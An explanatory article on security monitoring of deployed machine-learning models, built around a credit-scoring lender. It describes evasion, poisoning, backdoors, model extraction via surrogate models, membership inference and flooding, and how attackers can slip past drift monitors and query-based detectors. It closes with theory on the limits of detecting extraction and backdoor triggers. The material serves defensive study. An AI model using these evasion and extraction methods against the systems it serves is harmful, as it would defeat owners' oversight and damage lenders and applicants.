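# Security monitoring of deployed machine-learning models

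## How outsiders can act on a model that is in use

Security monitoring of a machine-learning model means recording the model's inputs, its outputs and how people use the service around it, in order to notice attacks. A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from data. A training procedure adjusts the model's numbers, called parameters or weights, until its outputs fit a set of past examples. The model is deployed when its owner starts using it on inputs that the owner did not choose. Those inputs arrive at an endpoint, which may be a website, an app or an API (application programming interface, a channel through which one program sends requests to another), and the answers go back the same way.

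An owner cannot simply close the endpoint, because the model is there to answer queries from strangers. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) observe in *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, a guide for Microsoft's engineers, that many attacks begin with legitimate access to an API. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) similarly note in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* that when cloud companies sell predictions by the query, an adversary can probe the model through the same service that customers pay for. Writers disagree about what this means for the owner. Marshall and colleagues write of one attack that the "attacker is now in control of your model", while others doubt that an owner can achieve much by monitoring.

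A lender might run its credit-scoring model behind an API. Applicants state their income, existing debts, address and the purpose of the loan. The model estimates the chance that the applicant will repay, and the lender grants the loan if the estimate is high enough. From time to time, the lender retrains the model on past applications and the outcomes of those loans. Anyone can send an application, brokers with accounts can send hundreds and see the scores, and a smaller group of employees and contractors have direct access to the training data or the scoring code. What an attacker can do to the lender depends mostly on which of these kinds of access the attacker has.

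### Steering a single decision

In evasion, the applicant shapes the application so that the model gives the answer the applicant wants. The applicant needs control only over their own form. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example, a term they first applied to images with changes too slight for a person to see but large enough to change a classifier's answer. Such inputs exist, according to *Security and Privacy*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon textbook on machine learning in software, because a model learns only an approximation of the line between good loans and bad ones. Where the learned line departs from the true one, the model can classify a bad loan as good. An attacker who knows the model's inner workings can find such an input faster by computing which change moves the score most. An attacker without that knowledge can still search by querying the model. The US National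 Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) reports in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that recent methods which rely on queries alone typically need fewer than 1,000 of them.

*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) directly tested attacks on credit-scoring models, using about 396,000 loans from Lending Club, an American platform for lending between individuals. The attacks changed only fields that an applicant could plausibly misstate, chiefly income, the ratio of debt to income, and the balance and utilisation of revolving credit. Performance was measured by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen good loan above a randomly chosen bad one; 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. Under attack, the AUC of a logistic regression, the simplest model tested, fell from 0.904 to 0.862, and the number of loans it predicted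 would default fell by about 7 per cent, from about 17,232 to 15,947.

Niewzwaag and colleagues describe this damage as moderate, and their result may still overstate what a real applicant could do. Their attacker could compute how every change would affect the model, which ordinary applicants cannot do, and could move each number by up to a tenth of its range, which for income may be a large sum. A lender that checks payslips would also catch some of the false figures. Real attackers tend to use simpler methods. NIST describes a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without optimising the changes.

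Impersonation also works through the attacker's own application, but the attacker fills it with data that belong to somebody else, or to a type of person whom the model favours. O'Reilly's *Proposals for model vulnerability and security*, an essay of 2019 by Patrick Hall that takes many of its examples from lending and insurance, draws the line as follows: an adversarial example may be a random-looking combination of values, whereas an impersonator's record describes a real or at least typical customer and resembles identity theft. The attacker therefore has to know which profiles succeed, by trial and error or by asking the right employee, and gains a loan on terms that the profile deserves and the attacker does not. Attempts of this sort are common where money is at stake. In the second half of 2020 the identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition,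 many of them by people who wore masks or held up pictures of others in order to claim unemployment benefit. (NIST files these under evasion; the boundary is not a sharp one.)

Neither attack alters the model, so the next honest applicant gets the same score as they would have without the attack. The lender loses money on one loan, or on more if the attacker repeats the attack or teaches it to others.

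### Changing the model for everybody

Data poisoning is a change to the training data that makes the model learn what the attacker wants. The attacker needs some access to those data. According to the O'Reilly essay, employees, consultants and contractors at many companies have that access, with little oversight. One of them could alter the recorded outcomes so that the retrained model gives large loans to people like themselves or rejects a group the attacker wants to harm. An outsider has more limited access, but can supply a little of the training data by sending applications if the lender retrains on those it receives.

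NIST considers poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world because it requires control over training. The incidents in its taxonomy involve systems that their owners continuously updated with data the public sent. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users in 2016, and Microsoft took it down within a day. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. A lender that retrains its model once a year on audited loans is a much harder target than either system.

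A backdoor is a hidden rule, in a model or in its code, that a particular input triggers. An attacker can plant one by poisoning the training data, putting the same mark on a number of training examples and later on the input they want the model to favour. An attacker can also change the scoring code. The O'Reilly essay describes a hypothetical insider who changes a lender's program to return a favourable decision for an applicant aged 0 with 99 years at the same address. The essay calls this a "watermark attack", which can mislead readers today because a watermark now more often means a mark that owners put into a model to recognise stolen copies. The attacker needs access to the code or the training data, and can then get the decision they want on demand.

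Manipulation is a general term that covers evasion, impersonation, data poisoning and backdoors, in all of which somebody makes the model give outputs that its owner did not intend. After data poisoning or the insertion of a backdoor, the lender uses a different model from the one it tested for every applicant. With a backdoor, though, only people who know the trigger are likely to get different results.

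### Taking information out, and shutting others out

Some attackers want what the model has learned rather than a loan. In model extraction, an outsider who can query the model, such as a broker, records the applications sent and the scores received, then trains a new model, called a surrogate model, on those pairs. The extractor can use the surrogate in a competing product without paying for the lender's data, and can also practice evasion and impersonation on it. Marshall and colleagues warn that an attacker who probes a local copy may leave no trace in the owner's traffic.

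How closely the copy matches the original depends on the model and on how much each answer reveals. Marshall and colleagues note that when an API returns exact probabilities from a simple model, an attacker can treat the weights as unknowns and the answers as equations. NIST cites a proof that exact extraction is impossible for machine-learning models in general, so an attacker has to settle for a model that performs the task about as well. Engineers often train one model on another's outputs with the owner's permission, for example to make a smaller version. They call this distillation, but the same procedure is a form of extraction when the owner hasn't given permission.

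An attacker can also break into the live system and steal the file containing the model's weights. OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), a non-profit body that publishes security guidance, calls this a "direct runtime model leak" in *Runtime conventional security threats* and distinguishes it from copying a model through normal use. The thief gets the lender's actual model, and the protections are those of ordinary computer security, such as access control and encryption. A record of applications and scores would not show the theft, because nothing need pass through the endpoint. Extraction does pass through the endpoint, but it requires no break-in, and each query is one that a paying customer might have sent.

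Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a given person's record was in the lender's training set. The attacker again needs only to send queries. Models tend to fit the records they were trained on more closely than other records, so an unusually confident and correct answer is evidence of membership. In the simplest version, which NIST describes as efficient and widely used, the attacker compares the model's error on the record with a fixed threshold. Revealing membership can itself harm the person, for example if the training set consists of people who went bankrupt. *Security and Privacy* records no case of a malicious actor doing this outside research.

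An attacker can flood a model without knowing how it works, by sending so many requests that honest applicants wait or get no answer. An energy-latency attack is a form of flooding that needs fewer requests because the attacker picks inputs that take the model unusually long to process. The attacker may gain nothing beyond harming the lender or driving its customers to a rival. Flooding affects everyone who uses the service, but like extraction and membership inference, it leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

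### Why ordinary monitoring can miss an attack

Most owners of important models already monitor them, but for drift rather than attacks. Drift is change in the live data after training that no attacker caused, such as when wages rise, a recession begins, or an advertising campaign brings younger applicants. It makes a model less accurate over time. According to the 2019 O'Reilly essay, most monitoring looked for drift in the inputs as an early warning that accuracy would fall.

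The lender's procedure is roughly to record how income, debt and the other fields were distributed in the training data, compare each month's applications with that record, and look into any gap above a set limit. Later, as borrowers repay or default, staff compare predictions with outcomes and recompute accuracy. This second check is slow, since the loans in the Lending Club data ran for 36 or 60 months, and a lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. A March 2026 NIST report on monitoring deployed AI systems lists the lack of good data on true outcomes among the main barriers, and cites research that finds such data often delayed, costly or unavailable. It also treats checking that a system still works and checking that it is secure against attack as separate categories of monitoring.

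An attack can succeed without triggering a lender's checks on its input data or its model's accuracy. Suppose that 10,000 honest applications and 20 manipulated ones arrive in a month, and that each manipulated one overstates income by half. Average stated income rises by about 0.1 per cent. If the model is right on 82.6 per cent of the honest applications, as the logistic regression of Niewzwaag and colleagues was before any attack, and wrong on all 20 manipulated ones, its accuracy drops to 82.4 per cent. Chance by itself moves a monthly figure based on 10,000 cases by about 0.4 points in either direction. At the Lending Club average of some $14,100 a loan, the 20 attackers would have borrowed about $280,000. Niewzwaag and colleagues measured the fall in AUC on test sets to which they had applied the attack throughout, so a lender should not expect a similar fall from a few dishonest applicants.

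NIST considers poisoning that degrades a model on all inputs usually detectable from standard performance metrics. Targeted poisoning and backdoors change the output for only a small set of cases, so they can leave average accuracy unchanged. Extraction and membership inference do not affect accuracy, and if their queries resemble ordinary applications, they do not change the distribution of inputs either.

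Attackers could also exploit gaps in the tests for drift. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (2024) gives necessary and sufficient conditions under which changes in data escape commonly used detectors, along with methods for constructing such changes. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) points out that when attackers cause a shift, only the malicious cases change, and they change in response to the model in use, because the attacker studies it before trying to evade it. Most drift detectors are designed on the assumption that shifts are unrelated to the model.

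Owners can also mistake ordinary change for an attack. A recession alters applications far more than a few fraudsters do, so an owner who treated every departure from the training data as an attack would be wrong most of the time. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) rejects that approach for this reason, and adds that attacks usually make up only a small portion of incoming data.

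### Two error rates

Anybody who builds a detector for attacks therefore has to report its detection rate and its false-positive rate. The detection rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of honest queries, accounts or batches of queries that it flags, depending on which of these it judges.

If the same month brings 10,000 honest applications and 20 manipulated ones, and a detector flags 100 of the honest ones and 18 of the manipulated ones, its detection rate is 90 per cent and its false-positive rate is 1 per cent. The lender's staff receive 118 alarms, of which only 18, about 15 per cent, concern an attack. Most of the alarms are false despite the low false-positive rate because that rate is a share of the honest applications, which far outnumber the manipulated ones.

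The other 100 alarms are for honest people, whose loans the lender may now delay. OWASP's *Input threats* warns for this reason that overly aggressive responses to suspicious use can disrupt legitimate use. The lender could lower the detector's threshold and perhaps catch the last two attackers, but it would also flag more honest applicants. A detector that flagged everybody would have a detection rate of 100 per cent. A detection rate therefore means little without the false-positive rate at the same setting. The reader also needs to know what the detector was counting, because one per cent of applications and one per cent of brokers' accounts can be very different numbers of people.

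## The case that an attacked model is no longer its owner's

In March 2019 Patrick Hall, a data scientist at the software company H2O.ai, proposed in an essay for the technical publisher O'Reilly that companies monitor their models for attacks as well as for drift. He called the proposal an attempt to "brainstorm", wrote that he was no security expert and described his defences as tentative. A year later he and two colleagues, Gill and Cox, were more forceful in *Responsible Machine Learning*, a report also published by O'Reilly. They write in its engineering chapter, "Technology", that attacks can undo all the work a team has put into reducing a model's risks, because "once your model is attacked, it's not your model anymore". The attackers may have their own plans for its accuracy, fairness or privacy.

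Two other works develop this position. *Warning Signs* (Stalla-Bourdillon, Leong and colleagues, 2019) explains why older safeguards do not cover the new risks. Traditional security tries to prevent unauthorised access to data or software, but an outsider can change a model's behaviour without touching its source code and learn about its training data without opening the files. *Machine Learning for High-Risk Applications* (Hall, Curtis and Pandey, O'Reilly, 2023) presents the position in a textbook. Hall contributed to all four works, and *Warning Signs* cites his essay for its example of poisoning, so their agreement should not count as four independent opinions.

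### The argument in six steps

Put together from these texts, the argument runs as follows:

1. An owner who puts a model to use must accept inputs from outsiders and return outputs to them.
2. Outsiders can steer the outputs by choosing the inputs, and the outputs carry information about the model.
3. Controlling a model means deciding what it does, deciding who has it, and knowing how it behaves.
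4. An attacker who steers or copies a model therefore takes some of that control from its owner.
5. Tests before release and monitoring for drift do not look for this.
6. The owner must therefore watch the model in use for signs of attack.

The definition of control in step 3 is a reconstruction, since Hall, Gill and Cox do not explain what makes a model somebody's own. Their remark about the attackers' own plans implies that an owner decides what the model does. They also describe outsiders who use an endpoint as intended but keep the answers to steal the model's logic, which implies that an owner decides who has that logic. The part about knowledge comes from a warning, in both the 2019 O'Reilly essay and *Warning Signs*, that a determined attacker may come to understand a complicated model better than the people who built it. A lender whose staff cannot explain the model's scores has less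 control over it even before anyone attacks.

### How much control an attack takes

A lender that decides on strangers' applications cannot refuse all outside inputs, but it can limit them. Hall expects that asking users for more proof of identity and slowing down those who request many predictions may stop several kinds of attack. Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues suggest that an owner could replace exact confidence figures with "low", "medium" and "high", although customers may then find the answers less useful. They rank limits on access to outputs among the simplest and most effective protections, because every attack they describe except data poisoning requires such access.

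That exception shows that the argument is incomplete because it starts from the endpoint. An employee can poison training data or plant a backdoor in scoring code without querying the model. Hall, Gill and Cox add that the open-source packages and pretrained models that many systems depend on may already contain malicious code. The argument therefore needs to start from everyone who can affect the model, whether customers, staff or suppliers.

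By 2019, researchers had shown that inputs can steer a model and that outputs reveal information about it. Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues describe an experiment in which small black and white stickers on road signs made a classifier misread them. In another, researchers reconstructed an image of a person's face using only the person's name and access to a face-recognition system that returned a confidence score. Other researchers had copied models hosted by the commercial services BigML and Amazon Machine Learning. These demonstrations show what an attacker could do, but not how often anyone tries.

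The public record shows a large difference between being exposed and being attacked. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) reports an analysis of 169 AI incidents that the media covered between 1988 and 2021. About 95 per cent involved no attacker, which leaves eight or nine that did. The analysis was a joint project with BNH.AI, a law firm where Hall and Andrew Burt, who both co-wrote *Warning Signs*, worked, so the people behind it were hardly hostile to the argument. It probably undercounts attacks, since a company may never discover that somebody has copied its model and has little reason to tell a journalist if it does. It also ends in 2021. Even so, an owner cannot infer from an open endpoint that somebody is attacking it.

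Burt and Hall's *What to Do When AI Fails* (O'Reilly, 2020) offers a reply to this. It defines an AI incident as any behaviour of a model that could cause harm, with or without an attacker, and recommends monitoring for all such behaviour. On that view, the 95 per cent are also a reason to monitor, but for errors, drift and discrimination, which an owner could look for without looking for attacks.

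The same article offers a better criterion, which banks call materiality. It is the harm an error would do multiplied by the probability of the error. If 20 dishonest applicants could cost the lender $280,000, and the lender thinks such an attack has a 10% chance of happening in a given year, the expected loss is $28,000 a year. Security monitoring that cost more than this would need some other justification. The argument is therefore much stronger for a model that approves mortgages than for one that recommends films.

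Successful attacks also differ in how much control they take. After an evasion, the applicant has chosen one of the lender's decisions, but the lender still decides every other case and can retrain the model or switch it off. After an extraction, the lender's model works as before, but the lender can no longer decide who else has it. The 2020 slogan fits a backdoor best, because the lender is then unknowingly applying a rule that somebody else wrote.

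Taken literally, the slogan exaggerates. It is hard to dispute the more careful claim that an owner who learns of an attack often cannot tell at first how far it went. After finding one hidden rule in the scoring code, the lender has reason to doubt the model's other decisions until somebody has checked them.

### How copying leads to manipulation

An attacker can copy a model to prepare to steer it, although the argument treats copying and steering as separate ways of losing control. Suppose a broker wants to know what a client should put on a loan application. Without a copy of the lender's model, the broker has to try variations on the lender's own endpoint, where the lender can see a run of nearly identical applications.

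A broker who wants to hide the search can first build a surrogate model from a varied batch of applications and their scores. The broker can then change the income, debts and loan purpose thousands of times on a private computer, watch how the surrogate's score changes, and send the lender only the best version. The lender's records contain only the first batch, which may look like a busy broker's normal business, and the final application. The 2019 O'Reilly essay calls the surrogate a "sandbox" for planning evasion and impersonation.

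Developing an attack on a copy of the model works only if an input that fools the copy also fools the original, which it often does. In a talk that the US National Academies summarised, the computer scientist Dawn Song described adversarial examples that succeed against a target even though the attacker prepared them without querying it. She distinguished these from attacks that query the target as they go, which give the attacker more information. Training a surrogate on the target's own answers combines some of both advantages, since the attacker gathers the information once and can then test attacks privately on the surrogate.

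A surrogate can also help with membership inference. Hall describes an attacker who trains a surrogate on the target model's answers, then trains a classifier to distinguish records used to train the surrogate from other records. When applied to the original model, that classifier can indicate whether the owner's training data included a given person.

The owner has the best chance of noticing any of this while the attacker is still collecting answers, so even a lender that did not mind being copied would have a reason to look for extraction. But Hall points out that an attacker can sometimes instead match a model's predictions to data from elsewhere, as the news organisation ProPublica did with COMPAS, a proprietary model that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes. The owner would then have no suspicious queries to find.

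### What ordinary tests leave out

Developers normally test a model before release on past records kept out of its training, and report its accuracy or AUC. Hall and Burt (2019), in *Why you should care about debugging machine learning models*, object that such measures reveal little about whether a model is secure. The security chapter of O'Reilly's 2023 textbook *Security for Machine Learning* lists manipulation by insiders or outsiders, theft of a model's logic or data, and malicious code in third-party components, and states that standard assessment "will not detect them".

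The test uses past records from honest applicants. None of them combines an age of 0 with 99 years at one address, so a model with a backdoor triggered by that combination passes the test. Extraction doesn't change the model's accuracy, and the 20 manipulated applications in the earlier example barely changed the figures that drift monitoring tracks.

Some tests before release do look for attacks, though. Hall and Burt recommend searching systematically for inputs that draw strange responses from a model. In an example model of credit-card default, this search showed that low values for the two most recent payments produced strikingly high predicted probabilities of default. Hall also advises owners to copy their own models. A lender would fit a simple decision tree to its model's inputs and outputs and read the rules from the tree. If one short rule reliably leads to approval, a broker could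 discover it too.

Step 5 therefore holds for the usual tests but not for an owner who has taken this advice. Even a thorough search before release can only find weaknesses. It cannot show whether anyone is now exploiting them or whether an employee changed the scoring code after the test. To find out, the owner has to examine the model while it is in use, and can use the search results to decide what to look for.

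### Where each attack should leave a trace

The argument that the owner must watch for attacks because the usual checks miss them depends on an unstated assumption that attacks leave traces in something the owner can record. The checks for such traces in Hall's essay and the 2020 report fall into four groups: comparing how the model treats different groups of people, examining the inputs, examining the outputs, and recording how the service is running. The table arranges these checks by attack. A dash means that the two sources propose no trace of that kind, or none that they explain.

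| Attack | Discrimination | Inputs | Outputs | Operating data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | – | Strange combinations of values; values that worked in the owner's own test attacks | Large gap from a benchmark model; unusual activity inside the model | Many rapid queries while the attacker searches |
| Impersonation | – | Many similar records in a short time | Unusual activity inside the model | – |
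| Data poisoning | Worse results for one group | – | Unusually good results for staff or contractors; large gap from a benchmark model | – |
| Backdoor | Worse results for one group, if the hidden rule targets it | Unrealistic combinations of values | Large gap from a benchmark model | – |
| Model extraction | – | Random data | – | Many rapid queries from one user |
| Membership inference | – | Records nearly identical to training data | – | Many rapid queries from one user |
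| Flooding | – | – | – | Surge in requests, delays, or load on processors and memory |

A benchmark model is a simple, trusted model that the owner runs beside the main one for comparison. Of the four groups, "activity inside the model" fits best under outputs, though it is not strictly an output. In Hall's example, a model made of decision trees places each applicant in one of many final categories. If a category that held 0.1 per cent of the training data suddenly receives 75 per cent of an hour's applications, somebody may have found a profile that gets the result they want.

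No column has an entry for every attack. A lender that compared its model's decisions with a benchmark and did nothing else would have no means of noticing extraction or membership inference, because both leave the decisions as they were. Tests for discrimination cover the least. They can reveal a poisoned model that turns down one ethnic group, but an insider who poisons the data to get one large loan need not change any group's approval rate by a noticeable amount. (Hall lists discrimination tests against membership inference as well, without explaining how somebody's queries could alter approval rates.)

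Hall proposes a detector that learns the normal pattern of operating data, such as requests, delays, computer load and the number of simultaneous users, and raises an alarm at any departure from it. The detector might respond to many kinds of attack, but he accepts that it would show only that something was wrong, so staff would have to find the cause.

The table's entries are predictions. Hall mostly writes that a check "could" catch an attack, and he gives neither a detection rate nor a false-positive rate for any of them. Several of the traces also have innocent explanations. For example, a broker may send many similar applications because the clients work for the same employer. An attacker who knows what the lender records can try to avoid leaving the trace, for instance by spreading queries over many accounts.

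### Noticing an attack and regaining control

If a check reveals an attack, the lender knows that it has lost some control of the model but has not yet regained any. The first chapter of O'Reilly's 2023 textbook *Contemporary Machine Learning Risk Management* borrows a sequence from computer security in which an organisation prepares for incidents, identifies one, contains the immediate harm, removes the cause, restores the system and learns from the experience. Monitoring helps mainly with the second step, identification. Burt and Hall argue that it matters again near the end, to confirm that the repaired system behaves normally, but they also say that nobody can contain or correct a model's errors without insight into how it works. Brennen warns that finding the cause can take weeks and advises owners to decide before deployment what they will do with the system in the meantime.

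What the lender can recover depends on the attack. It can remove a backdoor from the scoring code by going back to an earlier version, if it kept one. It can retrain a poisoned model if it has a clean copy of the data and can identify it. After an evasion, it can refuse similar applications, although the money from the first loan may be gone. Extraction is the worst case for the argument, because closing the broker's account prevents further queries but leaves the surrogate in place. If the lender detects the extraction early, it can limit how good the surrogate becomes, but if it detects it late, it only learns what has happened.

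Comparison with a benchmark model comes closest to closing this gap. Under the scheme in the 2020 O'Reilly report, when the deployed model and the benchmark disagree by more than a set amount, the system issues the benchmark's decision or passes the case to a person. The owner regains control of that decision as soon as the disagreement is detected. This protects only against manipulation, and only if the attacker has not also altered the benchmark.

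An owner can also keep control by preventing attacks. Strict limits on which employees may change data and code make poisoning harder even without monitoring, and limits on queries slow down extraction. The authors always present monitoring as one measure among several. "Must" in step 6 is too strong for an owner who has little to lose or good barriers. The argument does establish the narrower claim that, without security monitoring, an owner whose model matters and whose barriers may fail is unlikely to learn of an attack from the usual tests.

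### The models this programme was written for

Hall limited his 2019 proposals to "popular, traditional predictive modeling systems", such as linear and tree-based models trained on fixed sets of data. A linear model weights its inputs and adds them up, while a tree-based model sorts cases through a series of questions. The 2023 O'Reilly textbook's discussion of attacks is also largely limited to such models. Its chapter on attacking one's own models, *Red-Teaming XGBoost*, uses a classifier built from many decision trees and data in fixed columns.

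Many of the checks depend on these features. A lender can reject an impossible age because age has its own column and a known range. It can compare two models' decisions by subtracting one score from the other. It can calculate an adverse impact ratio, which is one group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by a reference group's, because approval is plainly a favourable outcome. The lender can also compare new applications with a fixed training set.

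These checks are harder to apply to a large language model, which produces text in reply to text. Its users may ask about anything, so an unusual request is a weak sign of attack. No small, transparent model can write a comparable answer to every question, and two good answers may have almost no sentences in common. Owners would need a way to compare meaning, or would have to compare only narrower judgements, such as whether the model should have refused. A match with the training data is also weaker evidence, since an honest user may paste in a well-known article that the model was trained on. Discrimination tests still apply where the model makes decisions about people, for example by sorting job applications, but in open conversation the owner first has to define what counts as a favourable outcome.

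Another difficulty, according to Microsoft's guidance on responding to AI incidents, is that the same prompt can produce a harmful answer today and a harmless one tomorrow, and that there is no single line of code to correct. An owner who repeats a suspicious prompt once and gets a harmless answer has therefore not ruled out an attack. The owner has to repeat the prompt many times to estimate how often the answer is harmful, and again after any repair.

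Operating data carry over with the least change, because accounts, payments and request counts do not depend on the kind of model. Recording the content of queries becomes more delicate, because a lender's log contains the fields on a form, while a chatbot's log may contain anything its users typed. The textbook chapter *Security and Privacy* includes prompts and telemetry, the data a system records about its own use, among the things that owners of machine-learning systems have to protect.

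## The case against relying on monitoring

Hall gives no detection rates for these checks. Researchers could build better detectors and measure their performance, but some theorists have asked whether a detector with the desired properties can exist. Other researchers propose instead that owners reveal less in each answer, or design their systems so that less depends on noticing an attack.

### A limit on detecting extraction

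*Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (Ari Karchmer, 2023) takes up the theorists' question. An observational defence tries to recognise model extraction from the distribution of a client's queries. For example, a lender might compare the incomes, debts and loan purposes in a broker's applications with those in ordinary applications, and close the broker's account if the batch looks wrong.

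Karchmer requires a defence to be complete, meaning that honest clients can use the model freely, and sound, meaning that it catches clients who are trying to copy the model and stops them from succeeding. Completeness requires a low false-positive rate, and soundness requires a high detection rate. A defence can trivially achieve completeness alone by answering every client, or soundness alone by answering none.

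If a defence could force every client to send queries that look like a random selection of ordinary applications, a copier would have to learn the model from random examples, which appears to be very hard for some kinds of model. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (Vardi, 2026) gives recent evidence for decision trees. It assumes that learning with errors (LWE), a problem on which much modern cryptography rests, is hard. Under that assumption, no algorithm that must work for every distribution of inputs can learn trees with up to N leaves over N yes-or-no fields in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of N. The best known method takes roughly N^(log N) steps, which for N = 1,000 is about 10^30, ignoring constants.

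Karchmer's main theorem contradicts this hope for the same kind of model, provided that a cryptographic assumption called subexponential Learning Parity with Noise (LPN) holds. The theorem covers any model that a polynomial-size decision tree can compute, and any defence that runs in polynomial time. No such defence can be sound if it meets even a basic form of completeness. A copier can choose queries that reveal the tree and that no polynomial-time defence can tell from an honest client's, so the defence must either let the copier through or turn honest clients away.

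Many credit-scoring models are trees of this sort. The theorem means that their owners cannot be guaranteed a working detector, but it does not prove that every lender's detector will fail. Karchmer also extends the underlying technique to a wider range of input data, but that result assumes that each field varies independently of the others and covers only models that depend on a few fields. In real loan applications, income and debt are correlated, so a copier would also have to imitate such correlations.

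### Whether the assumption survived 2026

The theorem builds on *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021), which studies how to learn from queries while somebody untrusted watches them. Its conclusion is guaranteed only if the LPN assumption is true. LPN is the problem of finding a secret string of n bits from clues. Each clue consists of a random set of positions and whether the secret has an odd or even number of ones there, but a fixed share of the clues, say one in ten, are wrong. Without the errors, anybody could find the secret by solving simultaneous equations, but nobody has published a fast method that works with them. The subexponential version of the assumption is stronger than the ordinary one because it also rules out solving LPN with some algorithms whose running time grows faster than any polynomial.

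Mathematicians have not proved that LPN is hard. *Beyond LWE* (2026), which reviews the assumptions behind cryptography, describes a result that ties LPN to the worst cases of another problem. The result applies only when the clues are barely more reliable than coin tosses, and the other problem is only mildly hard. Confidence that LPN is hard therefore rests largely on failed attempts to solve it.

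That position is uncomfortable after the autumn of 2026, when AI systems overturned assumptions that many computer scientists had trusted. In October OpenAI and Anthropic published algorithms that refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic, takes time exponential in its number of variables, n. According to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), the new algorithms take time 2^(n log log n / √log n), up to a constant in the exponent, which is only slightly less than exponential. Their paper, *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, shows that many results that assumed the hypothesis still hold under an older and weaker one, with a very small loss.

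The new algorithms do not threaten LPN either. A much older algorithm by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman solves it in time of about 2^(n / log n), which is faster than the new bound for 3-SAT, so even a perfect translation of LPN into 3-SAT would not help an attacker. Both algorithms are also too slow to break the assumption that public-key encryption needs. According to *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (2026), when the share of wrong clues is constant, this encryption requires LPN to resist algorithms that take somewhat longer than 2^√n. For n equal to a million, and again ignoring constants, the exponent is about 1,000 for that requirement, 50,000 for the known LPN algorithm and 970,000 for the 3-SAT algorithm.

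At the end of November Anthropic released further AI-found results, on lattices, the mathematical objects behind LWE. LPN is the binary counterpart of LWE, so a break of lattice schemes would have been a bad sign for LPN. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that a panel of cryptographers found no new way for conventional computers to break widely used lattice schemes. The one new attack needs a quantum computer and far more than 2^1000 operations. But Zvi (2026) writes in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that OpenAI and Anthropic have made other, unpublished findings, which prompted a warning from the US National Security Agency. As of early December 2026 the LPN assumption stands in the published literature, but outsiders cannot know what the unpublished findings concern. If somebody did break LPN, Karchmer's theorem would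 no longer apply, but that would not give owners a working defence.

### What the theorem leaves open

A defender can reply, first, that the theorem covers only the queries a client sends. A lender also knows who pays for each account, when it was opened and which other accounts use the same card. If two brokers send applications indistinguishable from honest ones but pay from the same bank account, the lender could still notice the shared payment source.

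The theorem also concerns the best possible attacker, whereas real attackers have limited budgets and mostly use published methods. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) lists the number of queries that known attacks need to copy three small image classifiers. An attacker with images like the owner's can succeed with fewer than 10,000 queries, while one who has to generate artificial images needs between 2 million and 20 million. If a lender charged ten cents a score, the first attack would cost at most $1,000 and the second at least $200,000. The theorem does not settle how often detectors catch these ordinary attackers, and that has to be measured.

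Finally, a record of queries is useful even if no alarm goes off. If a rival launches a suspiciously similar product, the lender can search its logs for the accounts that could have supplied the data and work out how much they took. Dziedzic and colleagues point out that after-the-fact proofs of theft, such as watermarks, need some access to the stolen model and fail when the thief keeps it private. The lender can search its logs without that access. The prospect of such an investigation may deter a licensed broker who has signed a contract, but it will do less to deter somebody who opened the account under a false name in another country.

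### Recognising a backdoor's trigger

Theorists have studied the detection of manipulation too, and for backdoors the results are more mixed. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, a paper of 2025, define a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses an honest model and the distribution from which its inputs come.
2. A random draw from that distribution fixes the trigger.
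3. The attacker builds a second model that answers differently on the trigger but agrees with the honest model on all except a small share, ε, of inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives the honest model with an ordinary input, or the altered model with its trigger.
5. The defender, who may inspect the whole model, accepts or rejects the input.

A defender who guesses wins half the time. Christiano and colleagues call a class of models defendable if some defender strategy wins with high confidence against every attacker. The trigger must be drawn at random in the second step, because an attacker who could choose it could hide the backdoor too easily.

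If the defender has unlimited computing power, its chance of losing depends on how flexible the models are. Flexibility is usually measured by the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that models of the class can label in every possible way. The chance of losing is proportional to the VC dimension multiplied by ε, the fraction of answers the backdoor may change. A linear rule on 100 yes-or-no fields has a VC dimension of 101, so if the backdoor may change one answer in a million, the defender loses about one game in 10,000, up to a constant factor. The winning strategy is to train many fresh models on small samples of the suspect model's answers, let them vote on the input, and reject it if the majority disagrees with the suspect model. Small samples will probably miss the few altered answers, so the fresh models learn the rule without the backdoor. This strategy resembles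 Hall's comparison with a benchmark model and gives it some theoretical support.

That strategy can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that a fast version exists whenever a fast algorithm can learn the class from examples. But for polynomial-size circuits, a class broad enough to include any calculation that a computer can carry out quickly, no fast defender can do noticeably better than random guessing under standard cryptographic assumptions. In the proof, the attacker scrambles the model with indistinguishability obfuscation, which hides how a program works while preserving what it does, so reading the model does not help the defender.

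Small decision trees are much easier to defend, at least when every combination of fields is equally likely. The defender only has to count the tests an input goes through before the tree reaches a decision, and reject the input if there are too many. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of going through 20 or more tests, because each further test on a path halves the share of inputs that follow it. The trigger has to be deep in the tree, because if the altered answer came after only a few tests, many other inputs would receive it too, which the rules of the game forbid.

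Small decision trees are easy to guard against hidden rules, but nobody can reliably guard them against copying. Only an exceptional input can trigger a hidden rule, and the defender can see that the input is exceptional by reading the tree, whereas someone copying the tree can use ordinary queries.

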